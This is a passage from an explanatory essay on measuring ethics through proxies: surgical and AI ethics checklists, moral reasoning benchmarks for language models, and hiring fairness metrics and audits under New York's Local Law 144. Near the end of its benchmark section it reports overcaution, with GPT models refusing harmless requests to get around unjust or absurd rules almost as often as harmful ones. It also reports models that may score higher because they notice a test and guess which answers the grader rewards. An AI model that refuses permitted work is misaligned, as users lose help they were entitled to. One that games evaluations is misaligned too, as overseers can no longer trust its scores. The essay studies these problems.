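Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. With about 100,000 operations in each period, the difference in death rates has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no benefit to a fall in deaths of nearly a fifth, which would save many lives across a province, but not with a fall of almost half.

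The earlier study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement at the eight hospitals that year would look like an effect of the checklist. The Ontario study had the same weakness, but it covered far more hospitals, including those with no special enthusiasm for the checklist. Ontario also had less room for improvement, if its lower death rate reflects safer care and not just a different mix of operations. Less room for improvement can't fully explain the difference between the results, because complications in the earlier study fell at hospitals in rich countries too.

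Another possibility is that many surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, who doubted such figures. If Leape is right, the compliance rate was a poor proxy for use of the checklist, and the study measured the effect of requiring a checklist more than the effect of using one well.

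The eight hospitals, by contrast, introduced the list as part of a programme to improve communication within teams. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that their results improved even though staff did not complete every item, and describes a debate about whether the list or the accompanying change in culture caused the improvement. The trial can't separate the two effects, so a hospital that copies only the list may leave out the part that worked.

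Later research hasn't settled the argument. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes one from the United States in which surgical teams also received training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall death rate barely changed, and infections after most other types of surgery did not clearly change. When researchers examine that many outcomes, one may improve by chance.

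### When a checklist helps people think

Some checklist items work even if nobody reflects on them. A nurse who counts the sponges correctly while distracted has still made sure that none is left inside the patient. An NLP author who grudgingly adds a missing link to the data has helped other researchers. Ticking boxes is adequate for items like these as long as the ticks are true, which another person can check quickly.

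A "Yes" to "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" means very little unless the author has considered who might get hurt. Madaio and colleagues suggest that structural engineering is a better model for such checklists than surgery. Engineers use checklists to make sure the people on a project have met and discussed its dangers, including many that nobody could have listed in advance.

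Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use a checklist this way in training sessions. Groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case, using a deliberately incomplete list of questions. They have to decide which problems are most serious and what to do about them, then explain their choices to the other groups. That would make it difficult to answer "not applicable" to everything, though it doesn't prove that they will build better systems afterwards.

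An author filling in the EMNLP form alone on deadline day has little reason to think hard. The research is finished, so noticing a new risk only creates more work, and "N/A" requires no explanation. The same question would be more useful at the start of the project, when the answer could still change the design, and if the author had to answer it in front of a colleague who was free to disagree. In a company, it also matters whether a team can answer "No, and we need another month" without being punished.

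A checklist is most likely to replace thought when managers or regulators treat the completed form as proof that the thinking took place. People then have good reason to finish the form without finding a problem.

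## Can a test of moral reasoning show that a model has good values?

An ethics form depends on people who may be in a hurry or may want a launch to go ahead. Researchers can avoid relying on them by asking the AI model moral questions and marking its answers. Most such tests pair short scenarios with verdicts that the test's makers treat as correct, and score the model on how often its verdicts match. For example, if a man in a scenario reads his flatmate's diary and the label is "wrong", a model that answers "wrong" gets the point.

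*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers that test the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer. Researchers in only ten papers considered whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning one that sensible people could hold even if others disagreed.

ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is probably the most cited test of moral reasoning for AI models. Three of its sections are named after moral theories. In the utilitarianism section, a model must judge which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and online workers supplied the labels. The deontology section tests whether the model can apply moral rules, and the virtue ethics section whether it can identify character traits.

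In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of these sections. They disagreed with the workers' label on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarian prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context to be answered correctly. 18% of the deontology prompts required no moral reasoning, only knowledge of what is physically impossible. For example, a prompt might offer "the dog has flown to the moon" as an excuse for not walking it.

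The 19% figure comes from 100 pairs, so its margin of error is about eight points, and the two philosophers can also be wrong. Still, a model that agreed with them on every pair would score only 81% on this sample, while a model that had learned the workers' habits could score 100%.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also doubt that the sections test the theories they are named after. Maximising pleasure is only one version of utilitarianism, and some utilitarians care a great deal about rules. When a model answers that people should keep their promises, the deontology prompts can't show whether the answer is based on duty or on the idea that keeping promises makes people happier overall.

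### Whose answers count as correct?

Better labellers could fix some of these faults, but LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, think there is a more basic problem. A benchmark needs a ground truth, something that makes an answer right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, such as whether a photo contains a cat. They argue that AI researchers have assumed ethics is objective in the same way, and that benchmarking ethics is impossible without that assumption. They would rather talk about values, because a value always belongs to somebody, so researchers then have to state whose values they are using.

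A hospital could label the items in a moral reasoning test according to a policy that doctors always tell patients their diagnosis. A model that scored 95% would agree closely with that policy, but a family who expected the doctor to speak to them first might find the model callous, and the score would give them no reason to change their minds.

Some moral judgements are very widely shared, which weakens the claim that benchmarking ethics is impossible. Hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable to torture a child for fun, and a model that called it acceptable would be alarming in any country. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to stop looking for moral ground truth, but they make an exception for extreme cases, which seems right. However, testing only extreme cases wouldn't help a buyer compare two models that both condemn torture, because the buyer wants to know how they handle cases on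 which reasonable people differ.

Taking the majority view doesn't settle those cases either, because majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three labellers rank three values:

| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty |
| 2 | Kindness | Loyalty | Honesty |
| 3 | Loyalty | Honesty | Kindness |

Two of the three put honesty above kindness, two put kindness above loyalty, and two put loyalty above honesty. A model that matched the majority on every pair would have no consistent ranking.

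Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This allows for disagreement, but someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, so the question of whose values count still arises for borderline verdicts.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

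A model can also give an acceptable answer without basing it on good reasons. In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them based on the considerations that make them appropriate. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that he is concerned that researchers have begun to credit models with moral expertise because their advice sounds plausible.

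Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one, which they call the "facsimile problem". A model's answer may copy patterns in its training data without any moral reasoning behind it, and that data includes the well-known moral puzzles and much commentary on them. The researchers therefore propose new questions designed to mislead a model that relies on resemblance. One involves an unusual case of artificial insemination that complicates a family's relationships. A model might condemn it because it resembles incest, without checking whether the usual objections to incest apply.

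Another obstacle is that many considerations can affect whether an act is wrong. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to add and remove relevant and irrelevant details in a scenario and see which ones change the model's answer.

Testing a model on paired stories could show that its ordinary score is misleadingly high. Suppose a test has 100 stories about lying, and the lie is wrong in 90 of them. A model that always answers "wrong" scores 90%. If each story is instead paired with a version in which one changed fact reverses the verdict, and the model must get both right to earn a point, the same model scores zero.

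Testers should vary the wording as well. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the models' choices. But the same models were accurate on scenarios without a real dilemma, whatever the wording. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

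The last obstacle is moral pluralism, which better questions can't remove. Customs and norms differ across cultures and areas of life, so Haas and colleagues suggest that writing culturally specific tests may take an international effort. A model could then pass in one country and fail in another. LaCroix and Luccioni would presumably regard that as progress. May doubts that any current model is morally competent but thinks future ones might be. The paper sets out a plan for finding out, and the evidence so far comes from narrower experiments.

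### Finding the facts that matter

Most moral tests give the model a tidy story. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model, because the writer has already chosen which facts to include. In real life, a person who walks into a tense meeting has to notice what is wrong before thinking about what to do.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested how models manage without this help. In the first, six models and members of the public responded to 12 stories from earlier research. They had to pick out the morally relevant facts, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any information they still needed. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs.

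Kilov and colleagues' second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. The stories mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and the researchers removed morally loaded language that might give the model a clue. Professional philosophers also wrote responses, and 586 new raters compared all the responses.

The analysis gives each model a coefficient β, with the public's responses set at zero. The chance that a rater prefers the model's response to the human one is 1/(1 + e^−β), so a β of 0.33 means a 58% chance. The table uses this formula to convert the results for picking out relevant facts. "No clear difference" means the gap was not statistically significant.

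| Model | Preferred to the human response, published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models beat the public on the published stories, but none did on the new ones. Claude and Gemini also became worse than the public at weighing the facts. But in the second experiment, no model was clearly better or worse than the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, which suggests that the models' main weakness was noticing what mattered.

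The new stories had more irrelevant detail than the old ones, and the models couldn't have seen them in training, so either difference could explain the drop. The comparison also favoured people a little, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each story but took the first response from each model.

The raters' judgments are another weak point. On average, 73% of those who judged a pair in the second experiment chose the more popular response. Agreement was weaker than this suggests, because about nine people judged each pair, and nine people tossing coins would produce an average majority of 64%. The raters also thought the philosophers' responses no better than the public's, perhaps because philosophical training doesn't help much with everyday problems, or because people without it don't recognise when it has helped. Style could matter as well. Scientific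 American reports that Christian Terwiesch, who compared a model's moral advice with that of a newspaper ethics columnist, found the appeal of the model's advice hard to separate from the way the model delivered it.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a later test from the same lab, with 1,000 stories. The researchers asked models to list the morally relevant facts in each story, then added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat or other distractions and asked again. The models picked out much the same facts both times. Lazar thinks models may have more or less mastered this skill for written stories, but acknowledges that the test may be too easy, though one very small model failed it. The test also compares each model's list with its own earlier list, so a model that overlooked the same important fact twice would still look robust.

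### Grading the reasoning

A score for verdicts gives no credit for a good argument on the unpopular side. Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to grade the reasoning instead. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria. Each has a weight from 1 to 3 if a good answer should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if a good answer should avoid it. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. As Chiu and colleagues describe the scale, the score works out as

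score = 100 × (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight,

ignoring the minus signs. Suppose a rubric has good criteria worth 3 and 2 and a bad one worth 3. An answer that meets only the first good criterion and avoids the bad one scores 6/8, or 75.

An answer can reach either conclusion and still score well. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 53 and 55, which is not a statistically significant difference. Accepting either conclusion is an advantage over ETHICS, where an answer that disagrees with the label loses the point.

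The researchers then graded the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Chiu and colleagues conclude that skill at mathematics and programming has not fully carried over to moral problems. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because a model that makes no recommendation still meets a criterion against recommending a crime, but it gets credit for logic only if it writes out an argument.

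In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suspect that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. If so, the score depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes out as well as on how well it reasons.

### Does a rubric remove the proxy problem?

Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also report a score corrected for length. They multiply a model's average score by 1,000 and divide by the average number of characters in its answers. This lets a model score well with very short answers that meet none of the good criteria. Criteria to avoid carry about 10% of the total weight, so a model that met no good criteria but said nothing bad would score about 10 before the correction. Suppose it answered every dilemma with "Think carefully about everyone this could affect, and choose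 the option you can honestly live with." That is 99 characters, so the correction would raise its score to about 100. Anyone who read the answers or looked at the uncorrected score would notice. The problem would matter more if a developer used the corrected score as a training reward, as some now do with rubrics.

The wording of the criteria also greatly affects scores. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that models score low on MoReBench largely because of its rubrics. The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, without being tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. In the end, 44% of the criteria were changed, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for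 the same answers. That rise was larger than the 12-point gap between the best and worst models before the rewrite.

The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. Scores would probably have risen even if the original criteria had been fair. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 came last with 84.2. Small models may reason about these dilemmas as well as large ones, or the new rubrics may be too lenient to show a difference.

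Zhu and Lazar's other main evidence comes from having models write rubrics, as the experts did. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics. Four small models covered 81% to 86%, even though their answers to the dilemmas had scored only 54 to 58. Zhu and Lazar infer that models know the relevant considerations but often leave them out of an essay. This is plausible, but listing everything that might matter is easier than deciding what matters most. Zhu and Lazar accept that the rubrics can't yet test whether a model's recommendation follows from its argument.

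They also point out that a score of 60 or 70 is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same task. As a rough comparison, the experts' arguments for opposite conclusions scored 53 and 55, while the 13 models' answers scored between 63 and 75 on the original rubrics. This doesn't prove that models reason better, because the experts wrote only about 500 words each, on 30 dilemmas, but it does make a score of 70 look less like a failure.

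Rubrics mostly remove the need for a single correct verdict, but the proxy problem remains in the choice of criteria, their wording and weights, and the model that applies them. That model's decisions matched a human expert's fairly well, scoring about 76 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed criteria and false credits. All of this can be improved, but even a perfect grader could only show that a model had written a good moral argument.

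### What models say and what they do

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from behavioural competence, a disposition to act on them, and thinks that a person or a model can have either without the other. A fraudster, for example, can pass an ethics exam. Snoswell and colleagues judge that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. This fits with Jung and colleagues' finding that lower sexism scores on questionnaires did not predict less stereotyped reference letters.

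A model's stated values don't always agree even with each other. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's MINT lab, describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two psychological tests, one about values in the abstract and one about particular acts. The models' abstract values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements of the acts, compared with 17% to 38% for people. People are not very consistent either, and both models are old.

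In a more recent study, Lazar's lab tested whether models' preferences were coherent. The researchers wrote seven versions of a statement, each slightly more worth choosing than the last. For example, "save one person" might become "save a thousand". They asked models to choose between each version and an unrelated statement many times. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the one before it. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model without the usual training to behave as an assistant scored 10%. Lazar does not expect these choices to predict what a model would do in practice, but a tester can't predict much from incoherent preferences.

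The same lab tested behaviour more directly by asking models to help users get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. It also included requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, and Grok tended to help with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar attributes the GPT models' refusals to how OpenAI trained them rather than to an inability to recognise bad rules. If that is correct, these models could score well on a test of moral reasoning and still refuse requests they should help with.

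Models may also behave better when a question is obviously about ethics. Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* suggests asking whether it would help a model to know that it was being tested. Knowing this can help a great deal on a test of honesty, but not on a physics problem. In one of the newsletter's examples, taken from an animal welfare benchmark, a tourist asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit an elephant sanctuary. The question never mentions welfare, but when the newsletter tried it on a DeepSeek model, the model immediately identified an ethical choice in its written reasoning. The model wasn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. People who compare treks with sanctuaries online are mostly animal advocates, so the comparison points towards their answer.

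The newsletter goes further and suggests that higher scores on this benchmark may partly reflect skill at guessing which answers the grader will reward. It cites six models whose scores rose roughly in line with their scores on logic puzzles, which also reward working out what the puzzle-maker had in mind. Six models is a very small sample, and a general improvement in ability could raise both scores. The milder claim that stated preferences are fragile has better support. The newsletter cites a 2025 study of four leading models by Gu and colleagues, in which a minor change to a prompt's format could often reverse the model's choice.

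The newsletter favors tests that hide the ethical choice inside a long conversation or a task that the model carries out on its own. For instance, a tester could ask for a two-week itinerary in Thailand on a fixed budget and see whether it includes an elephant ride. Such tests cost more to build and run, and each covers only a narrow kind of situation. An itinerary without a ride wouldn't prove that the model cares about elephants, since visiting an elephant sanctuary might have been cheaper. The tester could check by swapping the two prices and asking again.

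## What does a fairness number leave out?

Researchers can count the outcomes of a model's decisions about people instead of asking it about ethics. If an employer screens job applicants with software, anyone who has the records can count how many men and how many women got through. This is closer to measuring behaviour than a questionnaire about sexism is, but the count is still a proxy for fairness, and two sensible ways of counting the same decisions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the software is fair.

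The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8.

Neither figure depends on who could do the job, but equal error rates do. They require the employer to turn away the same share of qualified people in every group, and to let through the same share of unqualified people. Calibration is a property of scores. If a calibrated tool gives some applicants a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of those applicants in each group are qualified. When a tool gives only a yes or no, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of the people selected from each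 group are qualified.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on workplace discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted common guidelines on hiring tests. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) calls this threshold a "rule of thumb" and "not a legal definition of discrimination". It was meant to keep the agencies' attention on serious gaps.

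The guidelines include exceptions to the rule, which the EEOC (2024) still printed beside it. Two examples show why the rule needs them. An employer that selects five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6 and fails, but chance would produce a gap that large about 65% of the time even if the employer treated men and women alike. An employer that selects 1,000 of 2,000 men and 840 of 2,000 women has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, though under equal treatment chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million.

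The ratio also depends on who applies. If an employer is known for rejecting women, perhaps only 20 exceptionally well-qualified women will apply. If it hires ten of them and 50 of 100 men, its ratio is 1.0. Another employer hires 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, then advertises more widely and hires 50 of 100 men and 50 of 200 women. It now hires more women, but its ratio has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5. The guidelines tell agencies to allow for both situations, but a program that only divides two rates can't.

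Courts don't treat the rule as the test of discrimination either, and they give more weight to tests of statistical significance, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. Even when a gap is significant, the employer can answer that the practice is necessary for the business. The question is then whether another practice would serve as well with less effect on the group. Watkins and colleagues object that popular fairness software reduces all this to one ratio and a cut-off of 0.8. They also point out that the ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of passes. A tool that passes 98% of group A and 94% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.96, but it rejects people from B three times as often as people from A.

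The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The department's announcement said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent. This objection is partly about targets, since an employer afraid of a low ratio might choose people by race to raise it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for adverse impact. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective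 date of the withdrawal and adds that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

### When perfect selection fails

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs as bus drivers, and 50 from A and 20 from B are qualified. An employer with perfect judgement selects exactly those 70 people. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.40, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. A second employer picks 30 people at random from each group. Its impact ratio is 1.0, so it passes, but on average 39 of its 60 new drivers are unqualified and it turns away 49 qualified applicants.

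The ratio looks useless or worse here because the example assumes that the employer correctly identifies who is qualified. In real hiring, somebody has to decide what "qualified" means. Suppose the employer counts anyone with five years' experience as qualified, in a city where bus companies rarely hired people from group B until recently. Perhaps 50 people in each group could drive a bus safely, but only 20 in group B have had the chance to gain that experience. The employer that selected "perfectly" has then turned away 30 capable people from group B. Its error rates still look flawless because it calculated them using the same definition of "qualified". The 0.40 ratio is the only figure so far that gives a reason to question the experience requirement.

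In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma or a test pass for its better jobs. The court's opinion cited census figures for North Carolina showing that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. People without diplomas had been doing the same jobs well. The court held that a practice with such an effect is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer normally has to show that its test is related to job performance.

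A low ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of unfairness. The ratio would be 0.40 whether group B has fewer safe drivers or the employer defines "safe driver" badly. Telling which is true requires evidence about the job, such as the accident records of drivers with two years' experience and with five.

### Why the criteria conflict

Real selection is neither perfect nor random, so the table adds a good but imperfect tool to the bus example, again taking the label "qualified" as correct. Each cell gives the figure for group A, then group B. The lottery's figures are averages.

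| | Perfect selection | Lottery | Imperfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 50, 20 | 30, 30 | 50, 20 |
| Share of qualified people selected | 100%, 100% | 30%, 30% | 80%, 80% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 0%, 0% | 30%, 30% | 20%, 5% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 100%, 100% | 50%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The tool finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups, and 80% of the people it selects from either group are qualified. Yet an unqualified A is four times as likely to get a job as an unqualified B. No amount of care in building the tool would remove this difference while leaving the other two figures as they are. Let p be the share of a group who are qualified (its base rate), t the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and v the share of selected people who are qualified. The share of unqualified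 people whom the tool selects is then

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

Suppose a tool selects the same share of qualified people in two groups, and the same share of those it selects are qualified in each. If one group has a higher proportion of qualified people than the other, the tool must select a different share of the unqualified people in each group, unless it selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones. For example, if 50% of the first group and 20% of the second are qualified, and the tool selects 20% of the unqualified people in the first group, it must select 5% of those in the second.

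The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in a 2016 paper on predicting crime. The same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. A calibrated score must have different averages in the two groups for qualified people, unqualified people or both, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes a dispute about COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. These claims could both be true because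 the recorded rate of reoffending was higher for Black defendants. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of equality a court should care about.

These theorems are about exact equality, and the conflict shrinks as base rates get closer, so they don't show that fairness is impossible. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, the same tool would select 20% of unqualified As and about 16% of unqualified Bs, a gap many people could accept. But when base rates are far apart, whoever picks a single fairness number also chooses which inequality to leave unmeasured. For bail, defendants who would not have reoffended have the most to lose, which is a reason to compare how often such defendants in each group get high scores. For hiring, the choice depends a good deal on how much one trusts the label. A typing test for typists is probably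 a fair enough label to calculate error rates from. If the label is past managers' ratings, the impact ratio has the advantage of not relying on them.

### A fairness number in New York law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios if they use software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring and promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and notify candidates that they use it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The summary must also state where the data came from and how many people fell into an unknown category (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*).

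This law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant's lawyer might still find the figure useful.

Employers also have considerable control over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight doesn't need an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even when a tool is covered, the rules don't settle whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

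For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell which of the other employers had a covered tool, so the missing reports don't prove that those employers broke the law. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in that study were above 0.8. But employers with bad results had the strongest reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, so the tools with published audits may be fairer than the rest.

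Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference from the 96% could come from counting audits instead of individual ratios, so an employer and a campaigner could quote different figures and both be accurate. The 2024 study's reports had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of reports would contain at least one.

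Gerchick and colleagues found more serious problems in the data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the ratios excluded those people. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects 30 more people who didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of worst case for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28%. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but readers of the audits can't rule it out.

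If an employer doesn't have enough records, the auditor may use "test data", and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random scores, like the lottery in the bus example, will tend to produce ratios near 1.0 for any tool, however biased. Employers may also pool their records with other companies that use the same tool, so the audit a company posts on its website may cover few or none of its own applicants.

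For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are from group A and four are from group B, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

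The city has not policed the law closely. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed the audits that 32 companies posted and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The law is still in effect, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) were advising employers on it in August 2026.

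### Choosing the number afterwards

An employer or vendor can get a good figure without inventing one, by calculating several and publishing the best. Meding and Hagendorff call this "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

A company can make its fairness number look better by choosing which groups to compare. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants, so the company can report a perfect ratio of 1.0 for both sex and race. But the ratio for white women or Black men, compared with white men or Black women, is 0.67. New York's law prevents this by requiring ratios for the combined categories. It doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejects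 nearly everyone over 50 could still get an excellent audit result.

A company can also choose which fairness metric to report. Meding and Hagendorff trained a simple model on a US health survey to predict how much medical care people use, then compared Black and white people on 12 fairness metrics. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people. A company accused of bias against either group could find a metric in its favour.

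Choosing the data takes even less skill. Suppose a tool selects 40% of one group and 30% of another in the long run, a true ratio of 0.75, and 100 people from each group apply every quarter. By chance, the ratio will be 0.8 or more in somewhat over a third of quarters. A company that can report its best quarter of the year has about an 85% chance of passing. Gerchick and colleagues don't accuse anyone of doing this, but they found that the periods companies chose varied widely. Some audits from 2024 appeared to reuse the previous year's data, while others added new records to old ones.

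Meding and Hagendorff recommend that auditors choose the groups before they see the data, justify their choice of metric, and publish confidence intervals. They also want auditors who test many groups to widen the intervals, since some gaps will appear by chance. In the health survey, the model was 12.1 percentage points worse at one task for one racial group, with an interval of 0.3 to 23.8 points, which just excluded zero. After a correction for testing 134 traits, the interval ran from 33.4 points worse to 9.3 points better, so the gap was no longer significant. Such corrections are standard in science and protect honest researchers from false alarms, but a company that wanted to hide bias could add 133 irrelevant traits, apply the correction, and announce that it had found no significant bias by race.

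They are also reluctant to have auditors report every metric, because the results would contradict each other and confuse people. It seems better to publish the counts so that anyone can calculate the metrics. Readers can then check other metrics even if an auditor argues for one.

### What defenders of audits answer

Defenders of audits can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer the law to nothing. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research group Data & Society describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, meant to make employers account openly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. Without the law, nobody outside these companies would have known about the random test scores. Publication made the flaws visible, as it did with Canada's impact assessments. The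 lack of a pass mark also helps, because an employer with a ratio of 0.79 has no special reason to push it up to 0.80.

Many critics want to keep audits and make them stricter. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to a public archive in a standard format and keep old audits online, which would make it harder to replace a bad result quietly. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also want other cities to pass similar laws with better data and metrics. They run a company that sells auditing software, so they would gain from such laws, but they also know the practical problems firsthand.

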